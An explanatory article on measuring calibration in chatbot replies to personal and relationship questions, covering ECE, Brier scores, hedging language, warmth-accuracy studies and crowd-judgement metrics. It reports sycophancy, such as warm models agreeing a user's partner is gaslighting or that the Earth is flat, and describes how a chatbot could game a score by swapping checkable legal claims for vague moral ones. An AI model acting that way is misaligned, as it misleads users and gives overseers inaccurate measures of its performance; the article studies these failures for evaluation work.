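# Evaluating the calibration of AI responses to questions with no correct answer

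## What calibration is, and why some questions leave nothing to check it against

Calibration is the agreement between how sure a forecaster claims to be and how often the forecaster is right. A weather service that announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Researchers apply the same idea to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model questions with known answers, ask for a probability with each answer, and compare those probabilities with how often the answers are correct.

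That comparison needs an answer key, and many questions people ask a chatbot have none. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), roughly 6% of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 were from people asking what they should do in their own lives, and 12% of those were about relationships. People ask whether to leave a partner, whether they wronged a friend, or whether their grief has gone on too long. An evaluator may well want to know whether the chatbot answers with a fitting degree of confidence or sympathy, but it is much less obvious what to compare the answer with.

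### The arithmetic of confidence

Under the usual definition of confidence calibration, when a model assigns a probability of 80%, it should be correct 80% of the time. This definition goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1982, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) restates it.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence each time, and gets 70 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, so the model is overconfident by twenty points. Real models vary their confidence from answer to answer, and a plain average can then hide the problem. If a model states 90% on fifty questions and 50% on another fifty, and gets 35 right in each half, its average confidence and its accuracy both come to 70%, although it is off by twenty points everywhere. The expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this. An evaluator sorts the answers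 into groups of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap within each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their average stated confidence, and $\bar y_b$ is the share that were right. For the model with the two halves, the ECE is 0.20.

The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the mean squared error of the stated probabilities, where $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ was right and 0 if it was wrong:

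$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

For the 100 answers at 90%, each of the 70 right answers adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 30 wrong ones adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for an average of 0.25. If the model had stated 70% for every answer, the score would have been 0.21, the lowest possible when all 100 answers get the same confidence. The remaining 0.21 is there because the stated confidence doesn't separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

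A system can score perfectly on one measure but not on the other. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a system that reports 50% for every answer on a set where half the answers are right. Its ECE is zero, even though its reports are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.25. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief.

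ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to test 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses at random among four options and admits to 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. The best models reached 0.103, the worst 0.367, and five of the fifteen did worse than the honest guesser. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so accuracy is no substitute for measuring confidence directly.

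Every term in these formulas contains a label $y$ that marks an answer as right or wrong. Without these labels, an evaluator can't calculate the formulas, because there is nothing to subtract from the stated probabilities.

### The other sense of the word

Writers on emotional conversations often use "calibrated" differently, to mean that a reply affirms, challenges, reassures or alarms the person roughly as strongly as the situation warrants. Response calibration is a fair name for this, and it need not involve a probability. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 AI companions on ten abilities, including one it calls "calibrated challenge". Other language models judge this ability on a scale from 1 to 10, without counting correct answers. The checklist covers whether the companion acknowledges a feeling before challenging it, frames the challenge as an invitation, uses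 the person's own words and resists flattery. Calibrated challenge was a common weakness among the companions.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot, "My partner hid a debt from me for two years. Am I right to leave?" The chatbot could estimate a 30% chance that the debt will affect her credit, and such estimates could prove right about 30% of the time. It could then tell her that anyone with self-respect would leave by morning. Its estimate would be well calibrated, but most people would consider its response badly overdone. Another chatbot could respond kindly, with measured language and gentle questions, but state flatly that she owes nothing, when that depends on the law where she lives.

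*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) divides supportive replies into Soothe (comfort), Reframe (another way of seeing the situation) and Endorse (agreement with the user's account of who caused what and who is to blame). For the woman with the debt, "two years of not knowing would shake anybody" soothes, "people hide debts out of shame as well as contempt" reframes, and "he betrayed you and you owe him nothing" endorses. All three can come in the same warm tone, so an evaluator can learn little from a reply's warmth about how far it takes her side.

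In practice the two senses often overlap. In discussing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user more than the case supports, Anthropic warns against "excessively confident verdicts" and gives the example of a model agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing one side. "Definitely" claims near-certainty about what another person did, which somebody could in principle check, while the agreement is a matter of taking sides. The classifier Anthropic used to count such conversations assesses pushback, steadiness under challenge, proportionate praise and frankness. It does not compare probabilities with outcomes, so a lower count would not by itself show that a model had become less overconfident. A model could also learn to write "it sounds as if he may have been gaslighting you" and still side with the user as much as before.

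An example in CompanionBench has both faults in one sentence. A woman who is getting married next year says she is terrified, and an AI companion replies that this is normal and that the couple are going to be so happy. Nobody has grounds to predict that they will be happy. Liu and colleagues object to the reassurance because it smooths over her fear of losing control of her own life. An evaluator who called the reply "miscalibrated" would have to specify whether they meant the unfounded prediction or the reassurance.

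### Hard to check and impossible to check

Most of the seemingly unanswerable questions that researchers have studied do have answers, but ones a model cannot find out. ConfidenceBench, for example, has a category called "Unknowable", which includes a question about the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. No model could work that out, so the best policy is to guess and admit to guessing. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues checked the kiosk's colour, and they score every guess against it.

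*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to correct a model's confidence without any labels. It adjusts a strong but overconfident model using its contradictions with a weaker, better-calibrated one. In the paper's example, one forecaster gives an investment a 10% chance of doubling in half of the cases and a 70% chance in the other half, which averages 40%. A second forecaster, known to be calibrated, always says 50%. They cannot both be calibrated, so the first needs adjusting, even before any outcomes are known. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the method cut the ECE of the stronger models by more than 40%. It assumes a reference forecaster that is at least roughly calibrated and an outcome $Y$ that exists but that the evaluator has not seen, such as whether the investment doubled. Nobody has defined such an outcome for a question like "Am I right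 to leave?"

A question with several correct answers is also different from a question with none. One popular way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question repeatedly and count how often its answers agree. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) shows that this method fails when many answers are correct, because the model looks unsure when it gives different correct answers. To show this, the evaluators needed questions whose correct answers they could list.

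Correctness labels become doubtful when a study includes open-ended questions. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks models' stated confidence over several turns of conversation, including on open-ended topics, and still scores each answer as right or wrong. Its limitations section describes accuracy on open-ended topics as "binary and potentially noisy", and its ECE results are most erratic on those topics.

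Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that doubtful labels distort measured calibration even on trivia. They asked two models the same 100 questions and checked by hand every answer that had been marked wrong. Four of these answers from one model and three from the other were correct. After they fixed those labels and removed one disputed question, about the origin of French fries, measured accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 and from 0.88 to 0.919. Calibration also looked substantially better, because a confident correct answer that is marked wrong looks the same as overconfidence. The study is small, with eight or nine real errors per model, and its setting "does not cover subjective advice", according to the limitations section. An evaluator who removed disputed questions from a set about partners and grief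 would have to discard most of them.

### Five ways for an answer key to fail

The question about the hidden debt has no answer key for five reasons. Facts are missing, and people with different values can reasonably give different answers. Nobody will observe what would have happened if the writer had chosen differently. The reply itself changes what happens. It is also unclear whether the writer wants comfort, information or a verdict.

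The woman has left out facts that could change a sensible adviser's answer: how large the debt is, what the money was spent on, whether her name is on the loan, and whether her partner confessed or she found a letter. Somebody could supply each of these. Her partner's own account is absent too, and a chatbot rarely hears it, so most conversations fill in only some of what is missing.

More information would also settle what she is asking for, and the chatbot could get it by asking her. If it doesn't ask, much depends on its guess. Chi and colleagues gave 2,991 Reddit posts to one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, about half from communities for venting and half from communities for advice, after screening out posts that used the words "vent" or "advice". Replies to the venting posts were 0.58 standard deviations higher on Soothe and 0.31 higher on Endorse. The difference on Endorse was still 0.23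 after Chi and colleagues adjusted for length, topic, negative feeling and conflict with other people. So how far the model took the writer's side was associated with the kind of message it seemed to be answering. OpenAI has a policy for one version of this problem. According to its *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), when a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" and should ask questions and weigh pros and cons instead. This policy removes the verdict but doesn't settle whether the questions and the pros and cons lean one way, or how far they should.

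Two advisers who have seen every bank statement and a full confession can still disagree about values. One may hold that two years of concealment breaks the promise a shared life depends on, and the other that people owe each other some forgiveness for what they do out of shame. Another document would not show that either is mistaken.

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) names this difference. An input is ambiguous when it lacks the context needed to judge it, and polyphonic when its meaning is clear but several valid perspectives on it remain. The paper's examples come from hate speech detection. A post containing a reclaimed slur is ambiguous until one knows who wrote it. "I hate boomers" is polyphonic because its meaning is clear, but people disagree about whether boomers can be a target of hate speech. When an input is ambiguous, a model should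 set out the possible readings or ask which one applies. When it is polyphonic, the model should show the perspectives, and might also try to match how common each one is among people. The debt question is both ambiguous and polyphonic.

An evaluator who confuses missing facts with differing values can misread a disagreement. If sixty raters out of a hundred say "leave" and forty say "stay", some of the split may come from raters who assumed different facts, such as gambling or hospital bills. Adding the facts to the question should shrink that part of the split but not the part that comes from values. Khurana and colleagues surveyed 64 papers on subjective tasks and found none that explicitly tested whether a model recognises which kind of input it has been given.

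Their two categories do not cover one problem with the debt question. If the woman leaves, she will find out how leaving went but not how staying would have gone, and "right to leave" compares the two. Hate-speech labels do not have this problem, because labeling a post does not change it and nobody has to live with the label that was not chosen. The nearest thing to evidence is an experiment in *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021), in which people struggling with a decision tossed a coin to help them make it. On important matters, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, people whose toss favored a change were more likely to make one, and six months later they were happier than those whose toss favored keeping things as they were. Because the groups were random, the difference is an effect of the toss, and Levitt takes it as a sign that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices.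 But it is an average over people undecided enough to toss a coin. Some of them may have left a partner with whom they would have been happier, and no interview with them could show it. More evidence of this kind would make the odds an adviser can quote more accurate, but it would not produce a label for one woman's case.

The reply can also affect the outcome. If a chatbot tells her that couples seldom recover from this sort of thing, she may stop trying, and then the couple does not recover. Economists faced the same problem decades ago. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's argument that any authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that changes the outcomes it was meant to predict, and calls this influence "performativity". It can make a forecast either less or more accurate. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), drivers who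 believe a traffic service may clog the route it calls fastest, whereas a gloomy forecast about a relationship is more likely to make itself true.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that one can always find predictions that are calibrated even though they influence outcomes, but adds that such predictions are not always desirable. Suppose the couple's chance of separating within the year is 20% if the chatbot says 20%, and 80% if it says 80%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and over many such couples both earn the same Brier score, 0.16. Knowing more about how the woman reacts to advice would let an evaluator work out that these two futures are possible, but it would not determine which one the chatbot ought to bring about.

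### When a reply is plainly wrong

People arguably say too readily that emotional questions have no ground truth. If a chatbot agreed with someone who wrote that she was worthless, or recommended patience to someone who asked whether she was right to leave a partner who hits her, hardly anyone would put the reply down to a difference in values. OpenAI has acknowledged that its GPT-4o model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it treated this as a failure to fix.

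The complaint is valid but limited. Khurana and colleagues make the related point that even in tasks everyone calls subjective, all raters agree on some items, and a model should recognize those items. Whether a question has an answer key therefore depends on its details, and knowing that the topic is relationships isn't enough to decide. If a user writes "My partner hid a debt", several answers are reasonable, but far fewer are if the partner also threatened her when she asked about it. Even without the threat, a reply is wrong if it misstates the law on joint debts or states the partner's motives as fact based on one message from the user.

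People can often recognise a bad answer without being able to say which answer is best, and evaluators already make use of this. CompanionBench lists 18 reply patterns that count against a companion, graded by severity, without specifying one correct reply to any conversation. Anthropic's classifier flagged sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations, in a study that does not settle what good guidance is.

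Ruling out bad answers isn't enough to measure calibration, though. Suppose an evaluator collects ten replies to the question about the debt and rejects three as plainly wrong. The 30% failure rate is a real finding, but the remaining seven replies include "leave", "stay" and "wait a month", and the evaluator can't compute a Brier score without marking each one right or wrong. Marking all seven right would not help, because a system that told one woman to leave and another in exactly the same position to stay, both with 90% confidence, would get credit for both answers.

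## Separating the parts of an answer that can be checked

The question about the hidden debt has no correct answer, but parts of a reply to it can be checked. Suppose the chatbot writes: "I'm so sorry, what a horrible way to find out. You're not liable for a loan in his name. It sounds like he'll do this again, and you probably won't regret leaving. Hiding it from you was a betrayal." A lawyer could check the sentence about the loan, but no expert could check the one about betrayal in the same way. An evaluator therefore has to separate the parts of the reply before calculating calibration.

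### Sorting the claims

The evaluator first splits the reply into statements that could be right or wrong independently of each other. Splitting by sentence is unreliable because one sentence can contain several such statements. For example, "You don't owe a penny to a man who betrayed you" contains a legal claim and a moral one, which need separate labels.

For each statement, the evaluator then asks what someone would have to observe to settle it. The statement is a factual claim if the evidence already exists somewhere, a forecast if the evidence lies in the future, and a value judgement if two people could agree on every observation and still disagree about it. Anything left over, such as an expression of sympathy, is tone, which asserts little but may well affect how the woman takes the rest.

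| Part of the reply | Kind | What would settle it | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're not liable for a loan in his name" | Factual claim | The loan agreement and the law where she lives | Now | A lawyer's time, and a separate answer key for each legal system |
| "It sounds like he'll do this again" | Forecast | Whether he hides another debt | Months or years from now | Following couples over time, and missing any debt that stays hidden |
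| "You probably won't regret leaving" | Forecast | Her own answer, if she leaves | Perhaps six months after she leaves | Repeated surveys, with many people dropping out |
| "Hiding it from you was a betrayal" | Value judgement | No observation would | Never | Paying raters shows how many people agree, which is a different question |
| "I'm so sorry, what a horrible way to find out" | Tone | No fact would, though people can judge whether it fits | Now | Raters' time |

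Evaluators need to make forecasts specific before scoring them. "He'll do this again" has no deadline, so it can never turn out false. An evaluator could rewrite it as "He will hide another debt of more than $500 within two years." They should choose the deadline and the threshold before seeing any outcomes, and should report the version they scored, since it differs slightly from what the chatbot wrote.

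The forecast about regret has another problem, because only the women who leave can report whether they regret leaving. They were probably the readiest to go, so their rate of regret may differ from what it would have been if everyone who got the reply had left.

"He was manipulating you" is a claim of fact, like the "definitely gaslighting" verdict, and is better labelled "factual, unsettled" than grouped with the value judgements as unscorable. Otherwise the evaluation would miss a model's overconfidence about other people's motives.

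### Reading confidence from wording

Chatbots seldom attach percentages to statements like these. In the example, the legal claim has no hedge, while the forecasts have "it sounds like" and "probably". To compute a Brier score or an ECE, the evaluator has to convert each wording into a probability.

The simplest way to convert hedges into probabilities is to use a fixed list in which "probably" always means, say, 70%. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) object that different readers take the same expression differently, and that hedges interact with each other and with the rest of the sentence. They describe a statement's confidence as a Beta distribution, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, over the probabilities that readers perceive. The mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is the average perceived probability that the statement is correct. The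 concentration, $\alpha+\beta$, is higher when readers agree more closely.

To find these distributions, Yeh and colleagues collected hedging expressions from three commercial models and had another model add each one to a set of statements that nobody can verify. Several language models then rated how confident each sentence sounded. Using unverifiable statements presumably keeps the raters' own knowledge from affecting the ratings.

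Once the truth is known, Yeh and colleagues measure how much it would surprise someone who had believed the wording. They call the measure Faithfulness Divergence:

$$\text{FD} = (\alpha+\beta)\cdot \text{KL}(S^{*}\,\|\,S)$$

$S$ is the distribution before the truth is known, and $S^{*}$ is the distribution afterwards, with 1 added to $\alpha$ if the statement was right or to $\beta$ if it was wrong. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $S^{*}$ is from $S$. Suppose readers take "he'll probably do this again" to mean a 70% chance on average, with $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 3$. The penalty is 0.21 if he does it again and 1.08 if he doesn't. If readers agreed far less but had the same average ($\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.3$), the penalty for being wrong would be only 0.61, because a vague statement misleads fewer people.

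The method can also correct a model's wording. It adjusts the average perceived probability to match how often the model's answers are right, looks up hedges that convey the adjusted probability, and has a language model rewrite the reply to use them. On three question-answering benchmarks and five open models, this improved calibration by up to 58%. The adjustment needs answers marked right or wrong, so an evaluator could fit it to the legal claims in a set of replies but not to the claims about betrayal.

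For emotional conversations I would want human readers as well, and ideally distressed ones, because the lexicon records how language models read hedges.

The phrase "it sounds like" weakens a forecast in "it sounds like he'll do this again," but in "it sounds like you've been carrying this alone" it is an ordinary way to show that one has listened, and few people would hear a probability in it.

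### Asking the same question fifty times

For a claim with a single correct answer, the evaluator can measure the model's confidence by repeated sampling instead of by its wording. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models each question 50 times. A language model grouped the answers by meaning, so that "she isn't liable" and "the debt is his alone" would count as the same answer. The evaluator takes the share of samples in the largest group as the tested model's confidence and compares it with whether that answer is correct.

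If the evaluator picks the most common answer and measures its share on the same samples, the measured share will be too high. For example, if a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common answer in 25 samples will have an average share of about 58%, although the true figure is 50%. Wang and colleagues avoid this by choosing the answer on one half of the samples and measuring its share on the other half.

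This held-out version had a lower ECE than both the same-sample version and the models' stated confidence in 12 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5.4 was right 34% of the time, and its ECE was 0.52 for stated confidence and 0.18 for the held-out method. For Claude Opus 4.6, stated confidence had the lower ECE, at 0.20 compared with 0.35 for the held-out method. It gave its most common answer in about 84% of samples but was right on only 48% of the questions.

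As Wang and colleagues point out, a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Evaluators can catch this for the legal claim because they have the correct answer to compare against, but for "Am I right to leave?" they can measure only consistency. If a chatbot answers "leave" in 45 of 50 samples, the evaluator has learned that the chatbot is consistent, and it would be a mistake to call it "90% confident and well calibrated."

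### Putting a known answer inside an emotional message

A model that answers a student's questions about the law on joint debts accurately may be less accurate when a crying woman asks them. An evaluator can test this by putting a question with a known answer in an emotional message. The correct answer stays the same, so the evaluator can directly compare the model's accuracy with and without the emotional message.

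Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used this design on a large scale. They further trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on 1,617 real conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten the chatbot's replies to be warmer while keeping their content. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions: 500 each on trivia, common falsehoods and medicine, and 125 on disinformation such as conspiracy theories. Each question appeared in 18 forms. It came either alone or with one of eight statements about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the model or the stakes, and each of these nine versions came with and without a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe.

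On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 8.87 points when the user added an emotional statement, and 11.9 points when the emotion was sadness, about 4.5 points more than on plain questions. It shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. Adding a wrong belief widened the gap to about 11 points. In one of the paper's examples, a user who is "feeling down about everything" suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

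These averages are smaller than the headline figure, which is the upper end of a range. In the press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describe the warm chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate".

Further training can damage a model whatever the tone of the replies it is trained on, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, or better. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* and got a different result. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source, and the version trained on replies with their original tone also got worse. On TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.74 to 0.65 whether the replies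 were warm or unchanged. The researchers attribute most of the damage to the mismatch between chatty training data and factual tests.

Warmth itself may still lower accuracy. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without any extra training, its trivia score fell from 0.732 to 0.620. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave the best trivia score of all the prompts they tried on that model. The effect of tone probably varies by model and by method. A tester can measure a drop in a finished chatbot's accuracy without knowing the cause, but attributing the drop to warmth requires a control trained on the same data. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the numbers may not hold for chatbots in use in late 2026.

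Other researchers vary the emotion in the message. Shi and colleagues built a test, EMOFACT, that places factual questions in sad, angry, happy or desperate messages. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026) describes a design with four emotions at several intensities, which could show whether stronger emotion leads to more errors.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence, which an evaluator could add. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 plain questions about liability for debts with 85% average confidence and gets 80 right. When the same questions appear inside emotional messages, it gets 70 right. If its average confidence stays at 85%, its overconfidence has grown from 5 points to 15. If its confidence drops to 75%, it has become less accurate but no more overconfident, and its hedges would give a user some warning.

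A warm reply can make a fact less clear without denying it. The Oxford Internet Institute's project page of the same title (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response". That reply is hard to mark right or wrong, so asking readers how likely it makes the claim seem would measure the harm better.

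### Forecasts and the coin toss

To check a forecast, the evaluator has to wait and then ask people what happened. Levitt's coin-toss experiment illustrates the work involved. For about a year from January 2013, visitors to his website said how likely they were to make a change and then tossed a simulated coin. There were 22,511 usable tosses, 1,686 of them about whether to break up with a partner. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later. About 30% of them had named a friend or relative, whom he also surveyed.

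The coin changed the behaviour of only a minority of people. On important decisions, those whose coin came up "change" were 11 percentage points more likely to report a change than those whose coin came up "don't". For break-ups, the difference was 17 points at two months and 16 at six months.

To get from the coin to the effect of breaking up, Levitt divides the difference in happiness between the two groups by the difference in behaviour:

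$$\text{effect of the change} = \frac{\bar H_{\text{change}} - \bar H_{\text{don't}}}{\bar A_{\text{change}} - \bar A_{\text{don't}}}$$

$\bar H$ is the average happiness of the group that got each coin result, and $\bar A$ is the share of that group who made the change. For break-ups, the estimated effect at six months is 2.70 points and the denominator is 0.157, so the two groups' average happiness must have differed by about 0.42 points. Levitt mentions both a seven-point and a ten-point scale, but some of the averages are above 7, so these points must be on the ten-point scale. The calculation assumes that the coin affects happiness only through the decision.

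The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 1.26 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 5.2 points. At two months the estimate was 0.64 with a standard error of 0.82, so an evaluator who stopped then would have found no clear effect on happiness.

The participants were also unusual: mostly young, male and highly educated, often fans of Levitt's work, and all willing to toss a coin over a serious decision. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months but only 8,159 at six, partly because the study ended before some people's second survey was due. People who had obeyed the coin were more likely to respond, which he thinks accounts for 25–30% of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at six months. Happiness was self-reported, and people may persuade themselves that a painful choice was right. Reassuringly, friends' reports showed that people who made a change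 were happier than those who didn't by a similar amount, but there were too few of these reports to check the estimate based on the coin.

Even if the 2.70 were exact, it would be an average over only the people whose decision the coin swayed, about 16 in every 100 of those who asked about a break-up. It leaves out everyone who would have left or stayed regardless, and the woman with the debt may be one of them. The average would also be the same whether everyone it covers gained 2.7 points, or three quarters gained 5 points and the rest lost 4.2. The study doesn't show which of these groups she is in, so it doesn't justify a chatbot telling her "you'll be happier if you leave".

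A chatbot can reasonably forecast the experience of people like the user. With a large enough survey, an evaluator could check a claim such as "About seven in ten people who leave in this situation say six months later that they'd do it again." The user's own forecast isn't a safe substitute. Among Levitt's participants who were certain they would make the change, only about 80% had done so after two months when the coin toss favored it, and fewer than half when it didn't.

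### A score for part of a reply

The main error at this step is to report a score on the checkable part as a score for the whole reply. Suppose 200 replies like the one at the start each contain one legal claim, two forecasts, one value judgement and one expression of sympathy, and 190 of the legal claims are correct. The chatbot is 95% accurate on the legal claims, which make up only a fifth of the statements. Reporting that it is "95% accurate on relationship questions" would be a mistake, because the figure would be the same whatever the other statements were.

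Ibrahim and colleagues chose tasks with clear answers. They acknowledge that therapy and personal advice differ from these tasks, and they describe their evidence on advice as early.

A score that covers only the checkable claims can mislead developers who train against it. A chatbot that replaces "you're not liable for a loan in his name" with "you shouldn't have to pay for his lies" makes one fewer claim that an evaluator can mark wrong. If it does this whenever the law is complicated, its score rises and the woman asking learns less about her legal position. The evaluator can catch this by publishing the counts next to the score: 190 of 200 legal claims correct, 400 forecasts awaiting an outcome, and 400 value judgements and expressions of sympathy left unscored.

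## Using the judgements of crowds and experts as the reference

An evaluator can ask a hundred people whether hiding the debt "was a betrayal", even though no observation can settle the question. A human judgement distribution is the share of a defined group that gives each possible answer. It shows what the group thinks, but not whether the group is right. It doesn't depend on the chatbot, so an evaluator can measure how far the chatbot's answers are from it.

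### Scoring against a split vote

Suppose 100 people read the woman's message and choose between "leave" and "stay", and 60 choose "leave". Evaluators of language models have usually treated the majority answer as correct and dropped the other 40 votes. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that the ECE stops making sense when it is computed from such majority labels.

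Their argument uses an "oracle", a model whose probabilities for every question match the shares of people who chose each answer. Its most probable answer is always the majority answer, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree. Because the ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, the oracle scores poorly even though it describes people's answers perfectly. Its score could improve only if its probabilities overstated how much people agree.

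Baan and colleagues demonstrated this on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which 100 people each judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, given "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom", 35 people said that "The woman is sewing" follows, 34 said that it contradicts the first sentence, and 31 said neither. On the test pairs, the oracle's ECE was 0.25. RoBERTa, an older language model that picked the majority answer for 74% of the pairs, had an ECE of 0.14 and so looked better calibrated than the oracle.

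Baan and colleagues propose three measures that use all the votes. In these measures, $f_c$ is the probability the model gives to answer $c$, and $\pi_c$ is the share of people who chose it.

The entropy calibration error compares how undecided the model is with how divided people are:

$$\text{EntCE} = H(f) - H(\pi), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy, $H$, is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally probable. A negative error means that the model's distribution has lower entropy than the crowd's.

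The ranking calibration score is the share of questions on which the model puts the answers in the same order as people do. The distribution calibration error is the total variation distance between the two sets of shares, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1:

$$\text{DistCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \lvert f_c - \pi_c \rvert$$

Here is how three models would do on questions where people split 60/40 between "leave" and "stay":

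| Model's probabilities (leave/stay) | Gap against the majority label | Entropy error | Same order as people? | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.40 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 95/5 | 0.05 | −0.47 | Yes | 0.35 |
| 40/60 | 0.60 | 0 | No | 0.20 |

The first model matches the crowd exactly, but it looks underconfident by 0.40 when scored against the majority label. The second scores almost perfectly against the majority label but is 0.35 away from the crowd. The third is as uncertain as the crowd but favours the opposite side, and the entropy error is the only measure that doesn't detect this. The third model is also closer to the crowd than the second when measured by distance, so an evaluator who cares which side a chatbot favours should report the ranking as well.

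Depending on the measure, a developer can conclude that a fix for overconfidence worked almost completely or only slightly. Temperature scaling, a common fix, uses one factor to make all of a model's probabilities less extreme. It cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model made fewer very bad errors, but it also matched people almost exactly on fewer questions.

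These comparisons need enough raters per question. If 60% of a population would say "leave", five randomly chosen people will often split some other way, and a model that states the true 60/40 will be 0.17 away from their votes on average. With 100 people, the average distance is 0.04. With one vote per question, the distance even favours overconfidence, because the 60/40 model averages 0.48 while a model that always says 100% "leave" averages 0.40. Baan and colleagues call their distance a proper scoring rule, but it reliably favours a model that states the true shares only when the evaluator knows those shares well. A Brier score calculated vote by vote still gives the 60/40 model the better score, 0.24 compared with 0.40.

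A chatbot doesn't usually give shares, so the evaluator has to obtain them, for example by asking for the same advice 50 times. If the chatbot says "leave" 45 times, it is 0.30 away from the crowd's 60/40 split. But a chatbot could reach a distance of zero by telling 60% of the women who ask to leave and 40% to stay, in which case each woman's advice would depend on chance. It makes more sense to score what a single reply conveys about how people divide, or to ask the chatbot how many people in 100 would say "leave".

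### Withholding a verdict, and saying "most people"

*Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) uses the distance between a model's judgements and a crowd's to decide when the model should abstain. A base model trained on majority labels assigns a probability to each possible label for a new text. No crowd has labelled that text, so a second model estimates how a crowd's labels would be distributed. The system gives the base model's top answer if the distance between the two distributions is within a set threshold, and abstains otherwise.

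The second model needs a lot of human data. For judging sentence pairs, the researchers trained it on ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per item. For hate speech, they found no dataset with more than five votes per item, so they trained a small model to imitate each of 24 prolific annotators and pooled the imitated judgements.

On 312 sentence pairs, the model could answer just 8% at 90% accuracy under the usual rule of answering only when its top probability is high. With Crowd-Calibrator, it could answer as much as 36%. The two methods were about equal on the main hate-speech test, at 69–70%. Crowd-Calibrator did better on three hate-speech datasets that the models had not seen, although the annotators worth imitating varied by dataset. "Accuracy" in these results still means agreement with a single label, the kind of reference Baan and colleagues reject. Khurana and colleagues respond that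 they treat the label as one draw from the crowd's opinions.

The method worked best when the score also included the entropy of the base model's probabilities, so that the system would abstain when the model and the crowd were both unsure. A higher score means abstaining sooner. On the debt question, with a crowd split 60/40, a model that gives 60/40 scores 0 + 0.67 = 0.67, and one that gives 95/5 scores 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55. The system would therefore make the model that matches the crowd abstain before the overconfident one. That is reasonable for a content filter, which should act only on clear cases, but it would be a poor way to measure whether a chatbot represents disagreement honestly.

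A chatbot that declines to give a verdict often describes what other people think instead. In their 2026 paper on kinds of subjectivity, Khurana and colleagues propose that the quantity words in such replies should match the real frequency of opinions. If 60% of people would leave, "most people would leave" is roughly right, but "almost anyone would leave" is too strong. An evaluator could test this by asking readers what percentage each phrase suggests and comparing their answers with a poll. If readers take "almost anyone" to mean 95% and the poll finds 60%, the reply overstates the share by 35 points.

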